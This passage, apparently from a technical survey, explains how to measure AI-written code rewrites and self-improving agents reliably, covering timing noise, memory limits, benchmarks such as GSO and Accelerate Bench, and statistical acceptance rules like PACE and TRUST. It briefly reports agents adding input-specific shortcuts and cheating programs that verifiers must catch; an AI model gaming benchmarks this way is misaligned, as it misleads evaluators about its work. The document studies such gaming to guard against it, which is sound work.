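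Chambon and colleagues tested how much the remaining error matters by simulating a timing system that had become faster or slower since it timed the human solutions. They stretched and shifted the stored human times by a fixed formula, then ranked the models' programs again. Under normal calibration, their best 32-billion-parameter model wrote a correct program that ranked in the faster half of human solutions in 50.4% of attempts, compared with 30.7% for the version trained only for correctness, a relative gain of 64%. The gain fell to about 15% under the simulated settings that made every generated program look much faster, but it never disappeared, and it grew when the programs looked slower. The order of the two training methods is therefore well supported, but the size of the gain depends heavily on calibration. Because the simulation moved all times by the same formula, it didn't test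 the effect of noise that changes the times of only some programs.

### EdgeKernelBench's stability criterion

In *EdgeKernelBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined several of these remedies to test model-written kernels on a phone and two small computer boards. They locked or checked the graphics processors' clocks, kept the phone's work on designated processor cores, and warmed up both the candidate and the baseline. They then timed the two in the same session, on identical inputs and in balanced order. Each pair of runs gave one speedup, and they reported the median.

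Their check on the timings uses the *robust coefficient of variation*, or rCV, which expresses the typical distance from the median as a share of the median:

rCV(x) = 1.4826 × median |xᵢ − median(x)| / median(x).

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. Zheng and colleagues call a measurement stable if the rCV is at most 5% for the candidate's times, the baseline's times, and the paired speedups.

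Suppose five runs of the new log routine take 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 and 5.2 seconds. The median is 4.0 seconds. The runs differ from it by 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.2 seconds, and the median of these differences is 0.1. The rCV is therefore 1.4826 × 0.1 / 4.0 = 3.7%, and the timings pass. The ordinary coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, would be about 13% because of the one slow run.

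Ignoring the slow run is sensible if another job interrupted it, but if the routine itself stalls once in five runs, a pass would hide a defect. A low rCV also shows only that the timings agree with each other, and they could all share the same error.

### What to compare the time with

An evaluator deciding whether to replace the incumbent would naturally time the candidate against it on the same machine. The speedup is a poor measure of how good the candidate is in absolute terms, because badly written code is easy to speed up. Zheng and colleagues compared the same models' kernels with two baselines on one of the boards. For single operations, the best model beat automatically tuned code from the compiler TVM on 51.0% of tasks. The best result against NVIDIA's TensorRT software was 43.2%, on nearly the same tasks. For combinations of operations, the best results were 13.7% against TVM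 and 5.3% against TensorRT.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's patch with an expert's. Its 102 tasks come from changes in the histories of ten software projects that made the code substantially faster. The model gets the code from before the change, and its patch succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version. If the expert's version takes 4.0 seconds on a single test, a patch that takes 4.2 seconds meets the speed requirement (4.0 / 4.2 = 0.952) and one that takes 4.3 seconds does not (4.0 / 4.3 = 0.930).

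Most tasks have several tests, and the way of averaging them can decide the outcome. Suppose a patch runs at 0.1× on one test, which means it takes ten times as long, and at 1,000× on another. The geometric mean, which earlier benchmarks often used, is √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10, apparently an excellent result. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.2.

They had seen agents add special shortcuts for particular inputs, which can produce this pattern. But the harmonic mean doesn't reveal every slowdown. As Liu and colleagues point out, speedups of 0.75× and 1,000× have a harmonic mean of about 1.5×, although one test now takes a third longer. If a rewrite must not slow down any input, the evaluator has to check each input separately.

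The expert standard is hard to meet. In 2025, the best model that Shetty and colleagues tested produced correct patches for about 70% of tasks but matched the experts on fewer than 5%. But a model can sometimes outperform an expert. For one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote a fast solver that ran 21 to 22 times as fast as the original program, while a solver by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran about 26 times as fast under the same conditions.

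Lin and colleagues instead compare kernels with a limit set by the hardware, which they call the "speed of light". A kernel has to do a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes. Even a perfect program can't finish before the slower of these two jobs is done:

T_limit = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / peak memory bandwidth).

One kernel must move about 126 MB and do 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in total. At the B200's 8 terabytes per second, moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, which sets the minimum running time, so more efficient data transfer could not lower it.

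The score then places the candidate's time T between this limit and the time of a baseline, T_base:

S = (T_base − T_limit) / [(T − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit)].

If the candidate matches the baseline, T equals T_base, so the two parts of the denominator are equal and S = 0.5. If the candidate reaches the limit, T − T_limit is zero, so the numerator and denominator are equal and S = 1. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a candidate that takes 75 microseconds scores 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67. Saving the last 25 microseconds would raise the score twice as much as saving the first 25 did, which makes sense because the last improvements are usually the hardest.

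Speedup alone is a poor measure of how much faster a kernel could still run. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over a simple reference program and its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than the reference but still took over ten times as long as the shortest time the hardware allows.

The limit is an estimate. Power and heat restrictions can keep a real chip from reaching it. The calculation uses only the dimensions of the data, not the values, so it misses shortcuts for data with a special structure. A measured time below the limit could therefore come from a legitimate shortcut, an error in the calculation or cheating, and Lin and colleagues mark such cases for review. Their baseline is secret and may change between releases, which would change the speed that a score of 0.5 represents.

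A measured comparison with the current version is still the most useful of the three for deciding whether to accept a rewrite. The hardware limit is better for deciding when to stop searching.

### Measuring memory

*Peak use* is the most memory a program holds at once. *Total allocation* is the sum of all the memory it requests during a run, including memory it has already freed. If a version of the log routine reads the log in 1,000 pieces of 2 MB and frees each piece before requesting the next, the pieces add 2,000 MB to its total allocation but only 2 MB to its peak use. Peak use determines whether the program fits in a machine's memory, while total allocation mostly affects speed, because every request and release takes time.

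An evaluator that checks memory ten times a second can miss a peak that lasts ten milliseconds. Many operating systems avoid this problem by recording the highest use so far, but that figure may be too high because a program's runtime system often keeps freed memory for later use. Lin and colleagues report that PyTorch, the software library their evaluator relies on, may do this, which can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage when a task needs more than half of the graphics processor's memory.

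Peak memory use usually varies less between runs than running time does, because heat and clock frequency don't affect it. But it depends on input size and the number of threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). One measurement on a small input is therefore almost as incomplete as a single timing, and measurements at several input sizes are much more informative.

In the log-routine example, a limit of 512 MB reverses the decision, because the candidate needs 900 MB. If the evaluator only records memory use, it can weigh the candidate's running time against its memory use. If the operating system enforces the limit, the candidate crashes and has no running time. The incumbent uses 400 MB, so if its memory use grows in proportion to the log, a log 28% longer will bring it to the limit as well.

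How a memory limit is enforced can change a benchmark's results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out with typed commands. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. A container has two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a hard limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so exceeding it even briefly could end an attempt.

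The company then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. Infrastructure errors, mainly killed containers, fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without limits. Success rates rose by 6 percentage points overall. They showed no clear change up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by 1.6, as the agent could now install large libraries and run test suites that needed a lot of memory.

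Loose memory limits allow some solutions that strict limits rule out. For example, when asked to fit a statistical model, some AI models first installed a large collection of data-analysis libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves with the standard library. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising the limit to five times the usual amount increased scores by only 1.54 points.

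Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of resources and the hard limit separately, with enough room between them for short peaks. For Terminal-Bench, a hard limit of three times the recommended figure removed most of the errors without a clear effect on scores. For a self-rewriting agent, running the old and new scaffolds under the same limits is at least as important, because a gain of several points may otherwise come entirely from the difference in limits.

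A program can often run faster by using more memory, for example by storing results instead of recomputing them, or by loading a whole file instead of reading it in pieces. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarce. On a machine with 2,048 MB free, five copies of the old log routine fit at once, but only two of the new one. If memory is the only constraint, five old copies process five logs in 10 seconds, and two new copies process two logs in 4 seconds. The 2.5× speedup shortens the wait for a single log, but the machine still processes one log every 2 seconds on average.

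Few benchmarks include this trade-off in the score. Zheng and colleagues stress that memory can decide whether a model runs on a small device, but their headline measures cover only compilation, correctness and speed. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both running time and memory use. It submits programs to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, which returns both measurements for each accepted program and the share of human submissions the program beats on each.

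### Accelerate Bench: timing whole applications

A faster kernel helps an application only in proportion to the time the application spends in it. Liu and colleagues therefore test changes to complete programs. Their benchmark adapts 32 tasks from supercomputing competitions, in areas such as molecular simulation, ocean modelling and genome assembly. An agent has eight hours to make a working program faster and can change the algorithm, the code or the build settings within the permitted files. Most tasks allow four processor cores and 6 or 8 GB of memory.

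During those hours, the agent can run a public test as often as it likes. The test rebuilds the program, runs it, typically on two inputs, and reports whether the results are correct and how long the runs took. A separate private verifier then rebuilds the final version and scores it, typically on four inputs, some larger or newly generated. In a simulation of air flowing around a wing, for example, the private inputs use different speeds and angles. The verifier alternates between running the original and the new version on reserved processor cores, with no network access.

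The reward for a correct program is the share of running time it saves:

reward = max(0, 1 − new time / original time).

A program scores zero if it is incorrect or runs out of memory. The new log routine, which saves 60% of the time, would score 0.6. A 10× speedup scores 0.9 and a 100× speedup 0.99, so further speedups add little once a program is already very fast. Memory use affects the score only if the program exceeds its limit, so a program that nearly fills its allowance gets the same score as an equally fast one that uses a tenth of it.

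Liu and colleagues tested the verifier on two of the tasks with 14 prepared programs. It accepted all six valid ones and rejected all eight that cheated or contained an error, for example by leaving out one of two required solutions. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only the faults the researchers thought of.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best of the 16 agents, cutting running time by an average of 67.4% across the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 49.2%, while the weakest agent managed 25.5%. Opus's average would have been 65.6% without the three tasks on which the provider's safety system stopped it. Of the 512 programs, 472 were correct, so the agents differed mainly in how much they sped up the programs.

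To find out how much of a score is noise, Liu and colleagues reran the verifier twice on 173 finished programs. An agent's average score typically moved by about 1.5 points. Ten programs changed between correct and incorrect. Seven of them had numerical errors close to the limit, and the other three each had one failed run. Scores varied more when an agent redid all the tasks from the beginning, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Below the two Claude agents, no agent was clearly better than the one ranked just after it.

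The results for individual programs matter more than these averages to an evaluator judging a single rewrite. When each of the 32 original programs was compared with itself, the measured speedups ranged from 0.92× to 1.02×. One heavily optimised program had a speedup of 63× in its original run, but about 20× when Liu and colleagues repeated the test on other processor cores with new input data. The speedup was very large both times, but quoting the first figure would have overstated it by a factor of three.

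Build and runtime settings can matter as much as the code. Liu and colleagues ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, with and without vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and with one or four threads:

| Vector instructions | Threads | Reference | Tested version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 30.6 s | 105.7 s | 0.29× |
| Off | 4 | 30.5 s | 30.7 s | 0.99× |
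| On | 1 | 30.7 s | 43.3 s | 0.71× |
| On | 4 | 30.8 s | 14.5 s | 2.12× |

All four gave correct results. The reference always ran with four threads and no vector instructions. An evaluator that ran the incumbent and the candidate with different configurations could measure a large gain or a serious loss even if their code were identical. In a different application, a candidate took 11 minutes with its default settings because it started threads for all of the host machine's 192 processors, although it could use only four. With four threads, it took 1.5 seconds.

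Liu and colleagues also measured the speedup from standard settings alone, using a fixed set of compiler and thread options. Only GROMACS became more than 1.25× faster, reaching 2.23×. That was slightly better than GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at the same task, so the agent would have shown no gain there over a configured baseline. Across the benchmark, using the configured programs as the baseline lowered the agents' scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so most of the measured improvement came from changes to the code.

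The effect of one code change can also depend on another. In QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sent more of the work to a fast simulator and postponed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. With neither change, the test took about 77 seconds. The simulator change alone reduced this to 51 seconds, and postponed loading alone reduced it to 76, a speedup of 1.01×. Together they reduced it to 8 seconds. Once the simulator change was in place, postponed loading gave a further speedup of about 6.4×, because only the fast simulator could run without the libraries.

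The test showed the full gain because each circuit ran in a fresh process and the timing included loading the libraries. If the evaluator had warmed the program up first, the libraries would already have been in memory and the test would have missed most of the gain. Even with the right set-up, an evaluator that tried postponed loading first would have measured a gain of about 1%, which is easy to mistake for noise, and might have discarded half of a nearly tenfold improvement.

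## How large must a measured gain be before a rewrite is accepted?

When a rewrite runs 2.5 times as fast as the existing code, as the new log routine does, noise of a few percent can't change the decision. Gains that large are rare in well-tuned code. A successful rewrite may save only 1 or 2 percent of the running time, which is often less than the difference between two runs of the same program. The acceptance rule then determines how many useless rewrites the evaluator accepts and how many useful ones it rejects.

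### Why the highest score misleads

The simplest rule, which researchers call greedy, accepts any rewrite that scores better than the current code. Suppose the current code is known to take exactly 10 seconds, and an AI proposes 20 rewrites that also take exactly 10 seconds. The evaluator times each rewrite once, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, or half a second. About ten of the rewrites will appear faster than the current code. The lowest of 20 such readings is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or about 9%, below the true value, so the rewrite with that reading will appear to take about 9.1 seconds.

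Picking the best reading favours lucky noise, just as repeating near-identical training runs did for the models in Epoch AI's test. Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, derive an upper limit for it. If the evaluator keeps the best of K readings, each with bell-curve noise of standard deviation s, the winning reading overstates the candidate's true value on average by at most

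s × √(2 ln K).

With 5% noise, the minimum measured gain for acceptance is 12% for 20 candidates and 19% for 1,000. Halving the noise would therefore lower the minimum more than cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 20.

Tian and colleagues saw this effect in their own experiment, in which the model Kimi K3 repeatedly rewrote the scaffold of a small travel-planning agent. In three of the later rounds, the winning scaffolds scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at selection, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. Two of these drops exceed 0.03, while all 13 rounds together raised the score by only 0.136.

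A lucky reading also distorts later decisions. If the evaluator stores 9.1 seconds as the new incumbent's time, every later candidate has to beat a time faster than the incumbent's average. A candidate that is truly 5% faster takes 9.5 seconds on average, and a single noisy timing would put it below 9.1 seconds about one time in five. In an early run by Tian and colleagues, one lucky score led the evaluator to reject the next eight candidates. In another run, four accepted edits added up to a net loss.

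One way to correct the stored score is to measure each rewrite again after accepting it and compare later candidates only with the new figure. But a useless rewrite stays in place unless the evaluator also repeats the comparison with its predecessor.

Using the same tasks in every round creates another problem, which repeated measurement doesn't fix. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such a loop to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. In a sample of 40 problems, some candidates will do better on those 40 without being better on others. The greedy rule favours these candidates, and the proposer may also learn from the results which changes suit the sample. A larger set helps, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the set's size, while the number of comparisons keeps growing.

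ZayxShawn tested the greedy rule on small language models that solved school mathematics problems. Another model edited their instructions, making one change per round. In runs where no large improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes. On 120 separate problems, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no gain, and the weakest model's score fell by 4.9 points.

New test inputs are often easier to create for programs than for agents. An evaluator can generate a new log each time the log routine is timed, as long as the generated logs resemble real ones, but each new task for an agent needs a reliable way to check the answer.

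### An acceptance test for running time

*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a more careful rule on real hardware. In September 2026, Claude and GPT agents spent 12 days speeding up three kernels for FuriosaAI's new AI chip, the RNGD, for a public competition. The final kernels ran on average 9.3 times as fast as the official baseline, and the entry ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard.

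Early in the run, the agents accepted a change only if it gained at least 3%. Most single changes gained less, so few passed. Such a rule can discard a large total speedup because small gains multiply. Ten gains of 2% each, for example, make a program 22% faster.

Late in the run, the agents switched to a statistical test. It submits the candidate and the incumbent to the chip in pairs, one second apart, and alternates which of them goes first. For each pair it computes

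g = ln(candidate's score / incumbent's score),

where a higher score means fewer processor cycles. For small differences, g is practically the percentage gain, so a 2% gain gives a g of about 0.02. After 11 pairs, the test computes

z = mean of g / (standard deviation of g / √number of pairs).

The expression in brackets is the *standard error*, the typical error in the mean. The candidate passes if z is at least 1.64, because a value that follows a standard bell curve centered on zero exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time. The test may stop after five pairs if z is above 4 or below −2. The agents submit a new version to the competition only if its estimated gain is also at least 0.5%.

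Suppose every reading has 5% independent noise, as in the example with 20 candidates. The ratio of two readings contains the noise of both, so g has a standard deviation of √2 × 5%, or 7.1%. Averaging over 11 pairs reduces this to 7.1% / √11 = 2.1%. The measured gain then has to reach 1.64 × 2.1%, or about 3.5%. For noise s per reading and n pairs, the general formula is

smallest passing gain ≈ 1.64 × s × √(2/n).

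A candidate whose true gain equals the 3.5% threshold passes only about half the time, since its measured gain is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs a true gain of 5.3%. Measuring four times as many pairs would halve the threshold.

Chun's readings were much less noisy, with those of the incumbent typically varying by 0.24% to 0.70%, depending on the kernel. At 0.7%, the smallest gain that passes under the formula is about 0.5%. One change divided a matrix multiplication differently between the two halves of the chip and cut that kernel's cycles by 2.8%. It passed easily, with a z of 8.07, but the earlier rule would have rejected a gain that small.

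An error rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to each test separately. If 20 candidates are all exactly as fast as the incumbent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The true figure for this test is even higher, because the test estimates the noise from the same few pairs, and when those pairs happen to agree closely, z comes out too large. Chun calculates that a candidate with no real gain passes 7% to 9% of the time, so the chance of at least one false acceptance over 20 candidates is 77% to 85%. For a true 5% error rate, the threshold would have to be 1.81 with 11 pairs and 2.13 with five. Stopping early and testing the same idea repeatedly add further errors. The 0.5% minimum gain prevents some false acceptances, but only when the noise is low. With 5% noise, nearly every false acceptance would show a gain well above 0.5%.

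Running the versions in pairs was meant to cancel noise that affects both, such as a temporary slowdown of the chip. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors in a pair would halve the smallest passing gain. Chun found a correlation of −0.001 in 1,354 pairs, so the pairing cancelled no shared noise. The two jobs had run at the same time in only 35% of the pairs with usable timestamps, and the source of the noise remained unknown. The alternating order still protects against steady drift.

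The test also had no verdict for slower candidates. Of 174 tests, 110 ended with the verdict "flat", meaning no clear difference. In 19 of those, z was −1.64 or lower, while chance alone would produce about 9 to 14 such results. Four of the 19 had a z below −8, which noise can't plausibly explain. An agent that reads "flat" may assume the change is harmless and combine it with others.

### Limiting the errors of a whole run

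*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test. The goal is to keep the probability of *any* false acceptance during a whole run below a chosen level δ, such as 5%. Each test gets its own error level α before it begins, and these levels may add up to at most δ. The probability of at least one false acceptance is never greater than the sum of the probabilities for each test, so the whole run stays within δ. This holds even if the result of one test influences what the proposer tries next.

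For a run of 20 tests, the evaluator could give each an error level of 5% / 20 = 0.25%. In the example with 5% noise and 11 pairs, this raises the threshold for z from 1.64 to 2.81 and the smallest passing gain from 3.5% to 6%. If nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be, test number k can get the level

α = δ / (k × (k + 1)).

These levels never total more than δ, however long the run lasts. The first test's level is 2.5%, but the twentieth's is only 0.012%, which raises the smallest passing gain to almost 8%.

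The guarantee depends on how the evaluator collects its evidence. The evaluator may screen candidates on old data, but it must then freeze the chosen one and test it on new observations. Failed and interrupted tests also count against the budget, and a restart must not reset the count. The candidate must be unable to change the evaluator.

Wu and colleagues show the danger of relying on screening, using a problem small enough to calculate every candidate's true value. Their system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds. A candidate passed screening if it did better than the incumbent on eight sampled tasks. When the system accepted every candidate that passed, 76.5% of 2,000 runs contained at least one false acceptance.

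A rule that rejects everything also satisfies the guarantee, so it matters how much evidence a real improvement needs. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number of paired observations for a test that assumes little more than that each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. If μ is the true gain and β the acceptable chance of missing it, the number is

n > (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points with an α of 5% and a β of 20% takes about 7,200 observations. Lowering α to 0.012% roughly doubles that number, and halving the gain to 2.5 points quadruples it. A much stricter α therefore adds fewer observations than one might expect, but small gains require many observations whatever error rates are chosen.

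ZayxShawn's rule, PACE, saves observations by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It gives the candidate and the incumbent the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. On each remaining problem, it places an imaginary bet that the candidate will win. The capital starts at 1, and each bet stakes half the current capital, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. PACE accepts the candidate if the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

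If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the expected capital never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the capital *ever* reaching 20 is then at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the capital after every problem and stop at any time. Doing this with an ordinary test would increase its error rate.

This limit applies to each candidate separately, so twenty useless candidates could still produce one false acceptance on average. The proof also takes the candidate as given, so it doesn't cover a proposer that learns from earlier results on the same problems. ZayxShawn leaves that effect to experiments.

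In one experiment, the agent's instructions contained a harmful sentence that the proposer could remove, so each run offered one large, real improvement among many useless edits. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each run and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems also accepted no false changes, so the experiment supports testing in general more than betting in particular. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, the greedy rule finished with the larger gain, 18 points against 14, although 17% of the changes it accepted were false.

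### TRUST: limiting the share of bad updates

Avoiding every false acceptance may be stricter than necessary. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a rule called TRUST, which limits the *share* of accepted updates that are bad. An update counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance ε. If R is the number of updates that a run accepts and F the number of bad ones among them, the *false evolution rate* is the expected value of

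F / max(R, 1).

A run that accepts ten updates, one of them bad, has a ratio of 10%. The maximum in the formula only prevents division by zero in runs that accept nothing.

TRUST collects evidence by betting, as PACE does, but it also uses partial scores and ties. It multiplies one factor for each task:

M = product of [1 + η × (Y − u) / u].

Y scores the candidate against the incumbent on a task, from 0 (a complete loss for the candidate) through 0.5 (a tie) to 1 (a complete win). η is the fraction of the capital at stake. If the candidate were worse than the incumbent by exactly ε, Y would average u = (1 − ε)/2. In the main experiments, the tolerance ε is 10 percentage points, so u is 0.45. Candidates tend to look too good on tasks whose results helped shape them, so TRUST raises u by up to 0.01, in proportion to the chance that the next task is reused.

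Because u is below 0.5, ties count in the candidate's favour. With half the capital at stake and no reused tasks, each tie multiplies M by about 1.06, and 56 ties in a row would bring it to 20. TRUST can therefore accept a candidate that changes nothing or is slightly worse. Gao and colleagues allow this to catch more real improvements, but small losses can add up. Wu and colleagues mention research on the same kind of gradual decline, called "bio-creep", in updates to medical prediction models.

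How large M has to be depends on an *error budget*, which starts at 0.30 in the main experiments. By default, TRUST spreads it evenly over the 30 rounds, so each round spends 0.01. The error level for the round is

α = amount spent × (1 + number of updates accepted so far),

up to a fixed maximum, and TRUST accepts the candidate if M reaches 1/α. Before the first acceptance, M has to reach 100. After four acceptances, α is 0.05 and 20 is enough. The test can become easier because one bad update among many is a smaller share. A language model may raise or lower the amount spent after reading the candidate and the history of the run. If it misjudges a candidate, it wastes part of the budget, but total spending stays within 0.30 and the guarantee still holds.

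Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with the greedy rule, PACE and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agents answered questions about texts or wrote programs, using the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Each of the six combinations of benchmark and model had five runs, with 200 validation examples and 300 others for the final test. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

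| Rule | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain, in points | Largest fall during the run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE | 1.11% | 8% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 | 0.05 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | none accepted | 0% | 0 | 0 |

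The version with the Hoeffding test accepted only three updates across all its runs. The choice of test probably explains this low number more than the error budget does. With 200 paired observations and an α of 5%, a Hoeffding test accepts only a measured gain above 17 percentage points, because it allows for the most noise the score's range permits. Dividing the 5% among 30 tests raises this threshold to 25 points. A betting test needs much less evidence when the candidate and the incumbent usually get the same result, and Wu and colleagues use one in their numerical experiment.

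Almost half of the updates the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement, yet its final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it beat TRUST in two of the six combinations. It accepted far more of the real improvements than TRUST did, which made up for most of the damage. In a typical run, its scores fell by about 5 points at some stage. That is a serious drawback if every accepted version goes straight into use, but much less so in an offline search.

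TRUST guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of the accepted updates make the agent worse by 10 points or more, which is far weaker than these results. The guarantee also assumes that the correction for reused tasks is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right size from data. On one combination, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement was 23% without the correction, 10% with the standard correction of 0.01, and zero with a correction of 0.03. The language model's advice raised the final score from 43.8% to 44.9%, but each figure has a standard error of more than a point, so the benefit is uncertain.

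### Do better rules or sharper measurements matter more?

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that self-improving agents stall mainly because noisy evaluations can't identify the good candidates that models propose. They completed 1,030 runs of seven methods that rewrite an agent's instructions, memory or scaffold.

In a separate test of selection alone, an agent repeatedly attempted 11 Terminal-Bench tasks with each of 100 sets of written instructions. The selector saw the result of one attempt per task, and the remaining attempts were used to estimate each set's true quality. Choosing by the observed result picked the better of two sets 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of the attempt picked the better set 45% to 49% of the time. The test was hard because a single attempt ends in either a pass or a fail,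 so many pairs were tied, and ties were broken at random.

The evidence that good candidates existed is modest. In another pool of 100 sets of instructions, the best set solved 57.5% of attempts, against an average of 49.2%. But each set had only 160 attempts, so the best of 100 equally good sets could score about 8 points above the average by luck. Zeng and colleagues also compared the pool with simulated pools in which every candidate was equally good. When the best candidate was chosen for each task, the real pool scored 3.4 points higher than the simulated ones, which is better evidence of a real but small difference between candidates.

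Complete runs of two of the methods showed the selection effect. Scores recorded during the search rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when the researchers evaluated the same versions eight more times on the same tasks, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Overfitting to the tasks can't explain the difference, because the tasks had not changed. Noise in single attempts was enough to produce an apparent improvement.

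Basing each selection decision on the average of 16 attempts instead of one raised the mean final score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best version's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. The acceptance rule was still greedy, but the averaging required 16 times as much validation.

The example with 5% noise and 11 pairs shows what each approach can achieve. Suppose a candidate is truly 2% faster. Its chance of passing depends on the noise per reading and on the rule:

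| Noise per reading | 5% error level for each test | 5% error level for a run of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 59% | 18% |
| 1% | over 99% | 97% |

The stricter rule reduces the chance of a false acceptance among 20 equally fast candidates from 64% to 5% at any noise level. But at 5% noise, it also rejects nearly every candidate with a 2% gain. At 1% noise, the evaluator can keep false acceptances low and still find almost all the real gains. Matching that at 5% noise would take 25 times as many runs, so a quieter machine is usually the better choice.

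An acceptance rule can reject good rewrites even when the measurements are good. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that requires gains on the tasks an agent fails to outweigh possible losses on the tasks it already solves. Suppose an agent fails 7% of its tasks, so a rewrite can gain at most 7 points. The rule allows the average result on solved tasks to change by up to 5 points, and it counts the whole allowance as a loss, which comes to 0.93 × 5 = 4.65 points. If measurement error adds another 3 points, a rewrite must gain more than 7.65 points, so the rule would reject even one that made the agent perfect. The paper shows that an evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating each candidate's actual losses, although smaller gains can still require increasing amounts of evaluation.

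A more precise measure can also be the wrong one to use. Chun's agents at first ranked candidates by the number of cycles the compiler planned, which has no timing noise. Four candidates with planned gains of 6.7% to 14% gained at most 2.7% on the chip. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of an agent's checks that reveal their failures is a far less noisy measure than the share of tasks it solves. But they recommend it only for diagnosis, since an agent that checks its work properly may still fail the task.

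The TRUST and PACE experiments and the Resolution Hypothesis study all scored how well agents did their tasks, not running time, so their percentages don't apply to a program timed on a quiet machine. The selection effect, the lucky incumbent and the error budgets still apply, because they follow from noise and repeated choice, whatever the evaluator measures.

PACE and TRUST would both need some adaptation to compare running times. PACE could count which version was faster in each pair, but a win by 0.1% would then count as much as a win by 50%. TRUST needs scores with fixed limits, so the evaluator would have to cap extreme time differences. Wu and colleagues warn that a gain in capped scores doesn't establish a gain in the original ones. A rewrite that is slightly faster on most inputs but stalls for minutes on a few could pass a test on capped scores and still take longer overall.

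Whether a better acceptance rule or more precise measurement matters more depends on what the model rewrites. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their hypothesis applies to programs that an evaluator can score repeatedly with little compute. Chun's readings suggest that it applies much less to them, since 11 pairs were enough to detect gains of roughly 0.2% to 0.5%. At that precision, a corrected threshold and an error budget would remove most of the remaining false acceptances and still let useful rewrites through. For scaffolds, measurement precision is the main limit. Tian and colleagues could distinguish two scaffolds on 48 tasks only if the scores differed by at least 0.07 with one attempt per task, or by 0.02 with 16 attempts. Many useful scaffold changes probably produce smaller gains, which no acceptance rule can reliably detect without more data.

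## How well do tests show that a rewrite still behaves correctly?

A faster rewrite is useful only if it still works correctly. The usual check is a *test suite*, a collection of tests that each run the program on one input and compare the result with the expected one. Passing shows that the rewrite gave the expected results on those inputs. *Equivalence* is a much stronger property, which requires two programs to give the same result on every permitted input.

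Take the log routine, which removes duplicate records. The old version goes through the log from top to bottom and keeps each record the first time it appears. Given the records

open, read, open, write

it returns open, read, write. Suppose the new version gets its speed by putting the records into a set, a data structure that stores each item once but doesn't keep the items in order. It may return write, open, read. A suite that checks only which records remain will pass this version, but anyone who reads the log afterwards will think that the agent wrote to a file before opening it.

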